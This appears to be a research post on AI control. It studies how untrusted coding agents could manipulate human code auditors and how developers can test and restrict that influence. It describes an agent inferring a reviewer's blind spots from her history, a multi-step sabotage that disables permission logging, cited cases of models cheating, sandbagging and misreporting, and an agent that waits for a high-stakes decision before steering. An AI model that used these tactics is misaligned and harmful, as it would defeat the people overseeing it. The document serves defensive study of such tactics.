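None of these studies gave the AI the kind of information an agent would get from a year of code review. A reviewer's age and political party barely help predict which bugs she misses. Her past reviews are much more useful, and the project's history may show the model all of the roughly 12,000 decisions she made that year.

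Suppose an auditor asks a question about 10% of the changes she reviews, but only 2% of those that alter configuration files. After 200 configuration changes, the model would have received about four questions, where her overall rate predicts 20. That shortfall is almost four standard deviations, so the model could infer with fair confidence that she looks less closely at these files. If they make up a tenth of her changes, she would review that many in about two months. The model could then exploit the gap without writing a more persuasive note.

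The experimenters also chose the AI's listeners. An agent that could choose its own listeners might gain more from knowing who is easy to persuade than from knowing how to persuade a particular person. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more and were more agreeable and extraverted were more likely to change their opinions. It also found that people's convictions tended to persist through repeated conversations. That is mildly reassuring about long contact, but an auditor opening a new change has no existing opinion to hold on to, as those people did.

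The 0.43 points is therefore a good reason not to put much effort into hiding auditors' ages and politics, but it is weak evidence about the value of hiding their past decisions, which are probably more useful to an agent.

### Twelve people are hard to hide

A developer can hide its auditors' identities by replacing their names with "reviewer", storing their decisions where no untrusted model can read them, and keeping agents away from staff lists and calendars. This may not be enough in a small company, because picking out one person from twelve takes only about 3.6 bits of information (log₂ 12). Suppose four of the twelve know the logging program, two of those usually work in the mornings, and one of them starts every minor complaint with "nit". The subject, timing and style of a single comment then identify that person. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which AI systems inferred people's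 personal attributes from their posts and messages.

The developer can weaken each of these clues, but each method has a drawback. Drawing auditors from all twelve hides which of them know the subject, but some audits then go to people who don't. Releasing replies only at noon and at six hides the auditors' working hours, but a change that needs three rounds of questions then takes at least a day. A trusted model can reword the auditor's questions, but it may change their meaning. Even if these measures hide individual auditors, a model trained on the twelve auditors' approvals will still learn what tends to convince them as a group.

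Blinded auditors can learn the withheld information just as easily. Only one agent may be working on the logging program, which would identify it, and people who read a model's notes all day will probably recognise its style. Krane and colleagues worried that case managers would inadvertently pass information to analysts, and twelve auditors who eat lunch together will pass it to each other. A developer can measure these leaks by asking auditors to guess which model wrote a change, and asking a model to guess which auditor wrote a comment. If the model is right much more often than one time in twelve, the rate expected by chance, the auditors are not really anonymous.

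### Patterns that blinded auditors miss

Auditors can detect some sabotage only by looking at several changes together. One change might stop the program from logging permission changes, another might let agents alter their own permissions, and a third might delay the alerts that would follow. Each could have an innocent explanation. If three auditors each see one change and don't know that the same agent wrote all three, they have no reason to connect the changes.

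Suppose 5% of honest changes contain an oddity of this kind. An auditor who sees one oddity should treat it as weak evidence. But if an agent has submitted four changes and three of them contain one, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 2,000. A company with many thousands of agents would see a few such coincidences, so the pattern would justify an investigation but would not prove anything.

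Forensic scientists have a similar dispute about whether hiding context makes experts less accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how examiners reach decisions. He showed that if irrelevant information leads them to accept weaker evidence of a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. But his argument concerns irrelevant information, and whether one agent wrote all three changes is highly relevant to whether they are sabotage, even though it doesn't affect whether each one works.

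The developer can give this job to an investigator who sees every change, which agent made it and all the auditors' decisions, but who approves nothing. The investigator also needs the auditors' real names to notice when one of them starts approving almost everything a certain agent submits.

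## Test whether the auditors can be manipulated

By the time an investigator notices that an auditor approves almost everything from one agent, bad changes may already have merged. A developer can find the problem earlier by red-teaming its auditors in a setting where a wrong decision does no harm. Published evidence suggests that counting auditors' decisions is much more informative than counting manipulative messages, but a small company will struggle to collect enough decisions.

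### How to run the test

Suppose the developer wants to know whether hiding an agent's rationale makes its auditors harder to mislead. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect code changes for which it already knows the right decision. These could be old changes that later caused a fault, old changes that have run for a year without trouble, and good changes into which an engineer has put one fault.
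2. Give a model a hidden goal that does no harm if the model achieves it, such as getting an auditor to accept a faulty change to a copy of the logging program that nobody uses.
3. Have an honest model write the messages for other changes, and give the auditors some changes with no messages at all.
4. Hide the rationale in a random half of the cases that come with messages.
5. Record whether the auditor accepts each change. Confidence, time spent and opinions of the model are worth recording too, but the developer should commit beforehand to judging the restriction by the decisions.
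6. Tell the auditors afterwards which changes were faulty, which messages came from the model with the hidden goal, and which of its statements were false.

This gives five groups of decisions to compare:

| Who writes the messages | Rationale | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | How often auditors accept faulty changes anyway |
| Model with a hidden goal | Shown | Steering success without the restriction |
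| Model with a hidden goal | Hidden | Steering success with the restriction |
| Honest model | Shown | How well auditors decide with honest help |
| Honest model | Hidden | What the restriction costs |

The steering success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group of changes that come with no messages. Suppose auditors accept 20% of faulty changes when a model argues for them. If they accept 8% without messages, the model's arguments account for 12 percentage points, and a restriction that lowers the rate to 10% has removed most of their effect. If they accept 18% without messages, persuasion is a minor problem and the developer should spend its money on better ways of finding faults. The comparison group also needs some good changes, or auditors will learn that a missing message means a faulty change.

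The test includes honest cases because a restriction could bring steering success down to zero just by making auditors reject everything. These cases also keep auditors from assuming that every message is a lie.

The copy of the logging program should run on machines with no connection to the company's real systems or to anyone outside the company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a security test at AISI in July 2026 in which a model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task.

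### A test on 10,101 people

Google DeepMind has run a test with a similar design on members of the public, without restricting the model's messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance about a policy or how to split an investment between two funds. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it instead had instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

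Akbulut and colleagues then measured opinions again and offered people two chances to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake bonus money on their chosen investment. In the health experiments, they could consult an adviser and pay for a trial of a food supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious. At the end, everyone got an explanation and had to take a quiz to check that they had understood it.

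The researchers measured the model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Propensity is the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative tactics. A second model counted these tactics, after the researchers had compared its judgements with 5,401 human annotations. Efficacy is how much more often people who talked with the model changed their beliefs or acted than people who read the cards.

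The instructions to manipulate had a large effect on propensity. The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The effect on people was much less consistent:

| Domain | Model compared with cards | Told to manipulate compared with goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and got more people to agree to sign | No significant difference |
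| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and got more people to stake money | Strengthened more existing beliefs, with no other significant difference |
| Health | The version with only the goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did | Reversed more beliefs |

The policy experiments are the most informative because they are the only ones in which the researchers counted tactics. The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, yet it didn't change significantly more beliefs or get significantly more people to act. With roughly 1,100 people per condition in each domain, the experiments could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but they would probably have detected a nearly threefold difference in results.

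The total is a poor guide because it adds together tactics that might change people's beliefs and tactics that might backfire. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model used some tactics, and less likely to where it used others. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations, and a model may use certain tactics mainly when a person is already resisting.

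This fits the experiments on political persuasion, where factual claims did more than psychological techniques.

### What automated tests miss

Many tests of manipulation involve no people. A model talks to a simulated user, and another model counts the manipulative messages. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) argues that such tests are useful because developers can run them regularly, but that they cover only the model's side of the exchange. A message's influence also depends on who reads it, what they already believed, and how long they have been interacting with the model.

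Suppose a developer adds a filter and the share of manipulative messages falls from 30.3% to 8.8%. The automated test would show a 71% improvement, but the policy experiments suggest that the auditors might decide no better than before. An agent that misled them only by choosing which true facts to mention would score zero for manipulation on this test and still get its changes approved.

When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often. A developer that relied on simulations alone could therefore misjudge both how often its model uses these tactics and how people react to them.

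The count is still useful evidence about the model. If an agent starts pressuring auditors without being told to manipulate them, the developer should investigate, even if every auditor ignored the pressure. Akbulut and colleagues go further and treat the attempt itself as a harm, because the model is trying to bypass a person's reasoning. Automated tests can also show when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is a good time to repeat the test with people. But a developer shouldn't drop a safeguard because the count is low.

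### A smaller test with right answers

The tasks in DeepMind's experiments had no right answer, so a changed belief could be an improvement. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a smaller experiment that is closer to auditing because they designed each decision to have one best option and three harmful ones. Each of the 233 participants faced three decisions, about either purchases or emotional problems. They rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

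The AI had three versions. One was neutral and tried to help, one had a hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

| Version | Shifts to a harmful option, purchases | Shifts to a harmful option, emotional problems | Shifts to the best option, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% |
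| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% |

The strategies didn't make people choose harmful options more often, which also supports DeepMind's finding, but they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of people whose AI had the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose AI had only the hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called the AI helpful (79% and 87%, respectively). Asking auditors whether an agent seems manipulative is therefore a poor substitute for checking the auditors' decisions.

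The neutral version shows why a test needs honest cases. More than a quarter of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option even when the AI was trying to help, so the hidden goal accounts for about 33 points of the 61.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% instead, which would make the difference about 26 points.)

With six groups, each percentage is based on only about 39 people, who made three decisions each. The effects are large enough to be credible despite the small samples. The lack of a difference between the two manipulative versions is less certain, because samples this small could easily miss a difference of ten points.

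### How many decisions a test needs

A developer that already has some safeguards will be looking for smaller effects. Let *p*₁ be the steering success rate without a restriction and *p*₂ the rate with it. The usual approximation for the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the restriction does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall from 20% to 10%, each group needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 decisions.

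| Fall in steering success | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 65% to 30% | 28 |
| 20% to 10% | 196 |
| 10% to 5% | 432 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,313 |

The effect in the first row is about as large as the one Wachowiak and colleagues found for a trusted adviser. Effects that large take little testing to detect, but the better the existing safeguards are, the more testing it takes to show that another one helps.

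Five groups of 200 add up to 1,000 decisions, which would take the twelve auditors a little under two days at 576 changes a day. If the developer mixed the test cases into a year's ordinary work, they would make up about 0.7% of the roughly 144,000 changes the auditors review. This seems a reasonable amount of work for a company whose other safeguards all depend on these twelve people.

Auditors may still be vulnerable even if none of them is manipulated during a test. If the true steering success rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials. A test of that size therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3%, and a model with that rate would have an even chance of getting at least one bad change through in 23 attempts. In general, *n* trials without a failure allow a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would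 take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The result provides even less evidence about individual auditors. A hundred trials give each of the twelve about eight, and someone who is fooled 31% of the time still has a 5% chance of making no mistakes in eight trials. An agent that can choose its auditor needs only one person who is fooled that often.

### Twelve auditors are not 200 people

The formula assumes the decisions are independent. That is about right if 200 people make one decision each, but the developer learns less from seventeen decisions by each of twelve auditors, because some auditors are consistently easier to mislead than others.

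Simulated phishing gives an idea of how much this matters. An organisation sends its staff imitations of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and records who clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds at an American university, with 192,840 emails to 19,341 employees. People who had clicked in one round clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, not from the earlier click.

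The gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between two results from the same person. Suppose auditors' decisions are similarly correlated, and the developer assigns six auditors to each group and has each make 34 decisions. The standard correction divides each group's 204 decisions by 1 + (34 − 1) × 0.11, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent decisions, far too few to detect a fall from 20% to 10%.

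The developer can reduce the effect of differences between auditors by having each auditor make half of her decisions with the restriction and half without it. An easily swayed auditor then raises the rate in both groups, so most of the difference between people cancels out. The result will describe these twelve auditors rather than auditors in general, but they are the ones the developer wants to know about. It will become less relevant if some of them leave.

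Two other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. An auditor who catches one attempt may be suspicious of everything for the next week and may warn her colleagues. Spreading the test over several months helps with this. If all twelve auditors judge the same 17 faulty changes, one unusually well-hidden fault could produce twelve failures, so it helps to use many different changes. The developer should also show each change with the restriction to some auditors and without it to others, so that an easy set of changes can't make the restriction look effective.

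### What covert tests do to the people tested

The test may not work well as training, even if the developer tells each auditor what she missed. Organisations have tried this with phishing tests for years, with disappointing results.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of an American hospital system over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training material, or only an error page if they were in the control group. Those in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of people formally completed them. People who completed interactive training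 were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the least effective email to 30.8% for the most effective. A developer could see its auditors' results improve from one quarter to the next just because the second set of test cases was easier. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) also found that staff at an Italian hospital were much more likely to act on customised emails than on general ones. A test of auditors should use messages about their own code, written by a model that knows the project, or it will probably understate the danger.

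Passing one test is also weak evidence that an auditor will pass the next. In the study by Ho and colleagues, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email in the first month, but after eight months 56% had done so at least once. A developer shouldn't exempt an auditor from a safeguard just because she caught the last three planted faults.

Training may even do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of 14,773 employees at a large company, found that voluntary training after a failed test made people more susceptible to phishing. The paper suggests that the training may have given staff a false sense that the company's security would protect them. Hydari and colleagues also found that clicking and then seeing the training page made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely, after allowing for lasting differences between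 people. People who engaged with the page repeated the mistake more than people who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that a mistake had no consequences.

Some of the evidence is more positive. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 2.9 million simulated emails at six institutions and found that repeated rounds were associated with fewer clicks. This could reflect learning, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so it could also reflect easier emails. Hydari and colleagues found that pages with a clear prompt to report suspicious emails largely eliminated the repeat clicking. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. According to Ho and colleagues, trained employees in that study did no better than employees who had only received emails warning of consequences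 for failing future tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that the threat exists.

Reminders may matter more for auditors, because sabotage is likely to be extremely rare and people tend to miss what they rarely find. Airport security services deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards whether she caught them. In the test above, 600 of the 1,000 cases contain a fault, so each auditor would get one about once a week over a year. This might keep her looking, but her results would show how well she audits when she expects a planted fault every week, so the developer couldn't rely on them after it stopped planting faults.

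Finding faults is an auditor's job, so auditors might learn more from each mistake than hospital staff do. But the average benefit in the best-controlled study was only 1.7 points, so a developer should use the test mainly to measure its safeguards. If auditors keep accepting bad changes, the developer should change what they see before trying to train them further.

Reporting seems to be the part of phishing exercises most worth copying. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and people kept using it throughout the study. With their reports, the company found hundreds of real phishing campaigns it had not seen before, and could detect a new one within minutes. An auditor who suspects manipulation should have an equally easy way to report it, because her report can protect the other eleven auditors even if she isn't sure.

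### Who stands in for the auditors, and for the untrusted model

Making 1,000 decisions takes auditors a lot of time, so a developer might prefer to test its restrictions on paid volunteers, but generalising from such a test is risky. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants from crowd-working platforms and found that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Nothing in these experiments resembles code review, so a developer can't use their figures as an estimate for its own staff.

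DeepMind has released the materials for running such manipulation studies, so others can reuse the method (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). A sensible compromise is to compare many restrictions on the model by testing them with outside engineers, who can at least read code, and then test the best one or two with the auditors themselves.

The model is a stand-in as well, because it argues for a bad change on instructions and not for reasons of its own. It may also know that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes of one pre-release test. Knowing about a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that another recent Anthropic model cheated on a task 34% of the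 time, but only 7% of the time when a line in its instructions called the task a benchmark. The author calls the result very tentative, and the line barely changed how often the model's predecessor cheated (57% without it and 53% with it).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less here than in tests of whether it will misbehave on its own, because the developer has openly told it to mislead the auditor. But an untrusted model might argue badly on purpose so that the developer concludes the auditors are hard to fool and relaxes the restrictions. To check for this, the developer can give the same task to a trusted model and a skilled human. If the untrusted model does worse than both, the developer should suspect that it is holding back.

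A good result also goes out of date, because auditors who resist this year's model may not resist next year's, which may be more persuasive and better at hiding faults. The developer should repeat the test with each major new model before that model's work reaches the auditors, and should expect the new steering success rate to be at least as high as the old one.

### The price of deceiving your own staff

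In a covert test, auditors can't know which messages are dishonest, so the company has to deceive people whose honest judgement it depends on. Ho and colleagues cite studies which found that phishing tests can cause stress and make people tired of security warnings, although employees in some interviews were glad of the practice. Auditors might resent such tests more than hospital staff do, because the tests concern the core of an auditor's job.

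The hospital system told its staff that it would run exercises, but not when, and promised that the results would not affect anyone's employment. The same promise seems right for auditors, since people who fear for their jobs will be reluctant to report that a model may have fooled them. The promise has a drawback if Hydari and colleagues are right that tests without consequences embolden people. A developer could address this by giving failures a consequence that isn't a punishment, such as requiring a second approver for that kind of change for the next month.

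The explanation at the end also has to list the false claims. An auditor who is told only that "some of these messages were false" may keep a false belief about the real logging program, or stop believing true statements from honest agents. The developer should give her the list soon after each decision, but may need to wait until her colleagues have judged the same change.

Finally, regular tests give auditors an innocent explanation for anything strange. An auditor may reject a proposed change because it stops the program from recording permission changes, but assume that the developer planted it as a test and tell nobody. If it was not a test, the developer has lost its best chance to discover that an agent is working against it. Auditors should therefore report every suspected attempt, and investigators should not know which reports concern a test until they have finished.

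## Weigh the influence blocked against the usefulness lost

A developer can test the auditors to measure how much each restriction reduces the model's success at steering them, and how much it worsens their decisions when the model is honest. Whether the restriction is worth having also depends on how often the model tries to steer them and how much harm a steered decision does, but the developer knows much less about these two things.

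### What goes on each side

A restriction prevents bad decisions that auditors would have made under the model's influence, but it also deprives them of useful help when the model is honest. Without the agent's rationale for the new logging program, an auditor may reject a good change or spend an hour on a ten-minute decision. She may also approve the change without learning why the records go through a queue, and then break the queue when she edits the program next month. Tests usually count only wrong decisions, so they understate the loss.

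Part of a drop in steering success may come from models becoming suspicious of all requests, including genuine ones. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested a simple advance warning on five AI models that received both genuine and malicious requests. The warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points on four of them. But one of the five, Gemini 3.6 Flash, carried out 48% of the genuine requests with the warning, down from 89% without it.

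Misinformation researchers use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they call any statement false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used it because earlier studies had suggested that preparing people for misinformation can make them doubt true statements too. But this trade-off isn't inevitable. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that such preparation lowered belief in false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20.

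### When a restriction pays

The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p* is the share of cases in which the model steers.
- *d* is the fall in steering success that the restriction causes.
- *b* is the fall in the share of good decisions when the model is honest.
- *H* is the harm of a steered decision.
- *B* is the benefit of a good decision, in the same unit as *H*, such as days of engineers' work.

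The model steers in a share *p* of cases. The restriction prevents a bad decision in a share *d* of those and saves *H* each time, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *H* per case. In the remaining cases the model is honest, and the restriction costs (1 − *p*) × *b* × *B*. It pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *B*

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even share:

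*p* = *bB* / (*bB* + *dH*)

The trusted adviser that Wachowiak and colleagues tested on people had a *d* of 35.0 percentage points and a *b* of 8.6. If a model steered 5% of 1,000 decisions, the adviser would prevent 17.5 bad decisions (50 × 0.35) and lose 81.7 good ones (950 × 0.086). The adviser is worth using only if a steered decision does at least 4.7 times as much harm as a good decision does good.

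| Restriction | *d* (pp) | *b* (pp) | Break-even *p* if *H* = *B* | If *H* = 10*B* | If *H* = 100*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted adviser, human study | 35.0 | 8.6 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| Trusted adviser, simulations | 22.3 | 14.8 | 40% | 6.2% | 0.66% |
| No messages from the AI at all, quiz | 15.1 | 12.2 | 45% | 7.5% | 0.80% |
| Rejecting good and bad work equally often | Any | Same as *d* | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

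The quiz figures come from the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people sometimes answered without a persuader. Silencing the AI was barely better than indiscriminate suspicion would have been, and the warning to Gemini was worse. Even if it cut Gemini's harmful actions by the full 21 points, the warning's break-even share would be 66% when *H* equals *B*. But if a steered decision is a hundred times as harmful as a good one is useful, even indiscriminate suspicion does more good than harm once the model steers in 1% of cases.

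The break-even share depends only on the ratio of *b* to *d*, so halving the loss (*b*) helps as much as doubling the protection (*d*). Halving the loss is probably easier. In the human study, the AI steered 65.4% of decisions when there was no adviser, so *d* could not exceed 65.4 points, which is less than double what the adviser achieved. A better adviser could bring *b* close to zero.

Every case, honest or not, also takes longer. If the extra minutes are worth 5% of *B*, the adviser's break-even shares rise to 31%, 3.8% and 0.39%.

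Doctors have long had a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what treatment does for someone who has the disease, and the harm is what it does to someone who doesn't. For auditors, the benefit is *dH* and the harm is *bB*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy to someone with a suspicious spot on the lung.

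According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. A developer may react the same way to a rule that recommends restricting an agent over a 1 in 400 chance that it is steering.

### Nobody knows how often the model steers

A developer can measure *d* and *b* by testing its auditors, and its engineers can argue sensibly about *H* and *B*. These tests don't measure *p*, because the developer tells the model to steer during them.

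Developers therefore rely on judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". That estimate may well be right, but it doesn't show whether an agent steers more or less often than once in 400 cases.

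Records of incidents don't provide a rate either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping the task and deception. Nobody knows how many tasks the 44 cases came from, and METR can't rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much worse incidents.

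Two studies of real coding sessions give rates, but the rates depend heavily on what each study counts. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their results in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened the review of their work in 1.9%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and counted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That is nearly 18 such episodes per 100 sessions, about ten times Transluce's rate for overselling.

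With a *p* of 18%, the adviser's benefits would almost match its drawbacks even on routine work. With 1.8%, they would match only if a steered decision were about 13 times as harmful as a good one is useful. Neither figure directly measures steering by a model with a hidden goal. Transluce attributes many of the severe cases of weakened review to overeagerness, and Tang and colleagues count only what users noticed and complained about, so successful manipulation would not appear in their data.

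It may be easier to choose a value of *p* and use the rule to work out how harmful a steered decision would have to be to justify using the adviser. If the model steers in one case in 1,000, the adviser is worth using when *H* is more than about 245 times *B*. At one case in 10,000, *H* must be more than about 2,460 times *B*. Engineers can at least discuss whether losing the record of what their agents do would do 245 times as much harm as a typical improvement does good.

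### A model that waits for a grave case

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the medical model assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. The auditors' rule similarly assumes that a model is no more likely to steer them when steering would do more harm. A model that behaves honestly until a decision is worth corrupting violates this assumption.

Suppose *H* equals *B* in the 99% of decisions that are routine and is 1,000 times *B* in the other 1%. The average *H* is then about 11 times *B*, and the adviser's break-even share is 2.2%. If the model steers in 0.1% of all cases, the developer will conclude that the adviser does about 22 times as much harm as good.

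But suppose all of that steering happens in the grave cases. The model then steers in 10% of them, while the break-even share for cases that serious is 0.025%. An adviser used only in the grave cases would prevent about 400 times the harm needed to justify it, and one used in every case would prevent about four times the harm needed. Multiplying the average *p* by the average *H* understated the expected harm by a factor of 91.

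A developer should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of decision. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer still has to guess *p* for the grave decisions, and the model's record on routine ones doesn't help. We would expect ten thousand honest bug fixes from an honest model, but also from a dishonest one that is waiting for a grave decision. The measured value of *d* may also be too high, because experimenters choose the test cases, whereas a dishonest model can wait for a case in which the restriction works badly.

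### The price of shorter, slower messages

A limit on length and speed can make an agent less useful even though it doesn't forbid the agent to say anything in particular. We can estimate the loss from the 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose limits cut the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and its persuasive effect by about 30%. Replies took 92 seconds each and conversations averaged 6.4 turns, so a listener waited nearly ten minutes in all.

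Ten minutes of waiting would be a lot for the twelve auditors. Each reviews 48 changes in an eight-hour day, so a conversation like this about every change would add 7.9 hours of waiting. They could read other changes while they waited, but would then have to keep several reviews in their heads at once.

The limit removes true information as well as false. If 81% of claims are accurate, as in the 2025 experiments, about 20 of the 25 claims it removes would be true and about 5 would be false.

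A developer might expect that halving what the agent says would halve its influence. It doesn't, because the logarithmic relationship means that each halving removes only about 2.6 points. That gives these estimates:

| Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) | Claims given up per point of persuasion, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13.9 | |
| 18.5 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| 9.25 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
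| 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

The first halving of the agent's claims removes only 19% of the influence. To halve the influence, the developer would have to limit the agent to about six claims. This makes sense if the agent drops its weakest claims first, or if later claims mostly add to a case that has already convinced the listener. A mild limit therefore gives the least protection per claim removed, with seven claims lost for each point of protection.

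The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because the coached debaters did much better than this with only four or five claims.

The experiment didn't test the word limit and the delay separately, so a developer should try a word limit alone first, which would save the auditors reading time. It should add a delay only if the delay improves decisions in its own tests. The political experiment can't be used to estimate *b*, because its questions had no right answers and none of its persuaders was simply trying to help.

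### Measures that overlap and measures that help each other

Multiplying the separate results may not accurately predict the effect of using the adviser and the limits on length and speed together. The adviser left 46% of steering success (30.4/65.4), and the limits left 70% of the persuasive effect. Multiplying these gives 0.46 × 0.70, or 32%, which would bring steering success down from 65.4% to about 21%.

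One problem is that the 46% refers to decisions and the 70% to opinions. A bigger problem is that Wachowiak and colleagues had already told their AI to keep its messages to two to four sentences. Both the 65.4% and the 30.4% come from that setup, so a further length limit might add very little.

Multiplying the measures' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which is as doubtful here as it is for two trusted models checking the same change. If two measures each block half of all attempts, anywhere from none to half of the attempts can get past both, depending on how many of the same attempts they block.

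A filter that deletes deadlines and compliments from a note addresses many of the same tactics as an adviser that looks for false urgency and emotional pressure, and neither does much about a calm note that leaves out one important fact. Using both could even be worse than using the adviser alone, because the filter may delete the remark that would have alerted the adviser. If a developer uses both, the adviser should read the unfiltered note.

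*AI Watchdog* (2026) found a similarly disappointing result when it tested warnings on people. A warning that appeared at the relevant moment in a conversation reduced compliance with an AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. The researchers expected the warning to work better if people had to engage with it before continuing, but that version did not significantly reduce compliance at all.

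Other measures help each other. Suppose an auditor who reads the code notices the missing permission changes 20% of the time, and the agent's note then talks her out of her objection in half of those cases. She stops 10% of such changes. Two measures could help her:

- An ordinary program compares the two logs, which raises her chance of noticing to 80%. She now stops 40% of the changes.
- She records her decision before reading the note, which lowers the chance that it talks her out of an objection to 10%. She now stops 18%.
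- With both, she stops 72%.

In this invented example too, multiplying the separate reductions would have been badly wrong. The comparison alone reduces the share of bad changes that pass from 90% to 60%, and the early decision alone reduces it to 82%. Multiplying those reductions predicts that 55% would pass with both measures, but only 28% do. The measures work so well together because the early decision protects only objections she has already formed, and the comparison helps her form many more.

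An extra measure also has to block enough influence to justify the usefulness it loses. With the adviser in place, only 30.4 points of steering success are left to remove. If a second measure removes 10 of them and loses another 8.6 points of good decisions, its break-even share is 46% when *H* equals *B*, and 7.9% when *H* is ten times *B*. Both shares are far above the adviser's. Developers should test measures in the combinations they plan to use, and stop adding them when the usefulness lost to the next one would outweigh the influence it blocks.

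### Three kinds of decision for twelve auditors

The twelve auditors can't give every decision the same care. If two of them spent an hour each on every change, the team would get through 48 a day instead of 576. The rule suggests spending that much time where *H* is large compared with *B*.

| | Routine, reversible change | Research result that is hard to check | Decision about the model's own permissions |
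|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A new button in an internal tool | A claim that a new training method works better | A request to edit the logging program without review |
| Assumed *H* | About *B* | 10*B* | 100*B* or more |
| Adviser's break-even *p* | 20% | At least 4.3% | 0.22% or less |
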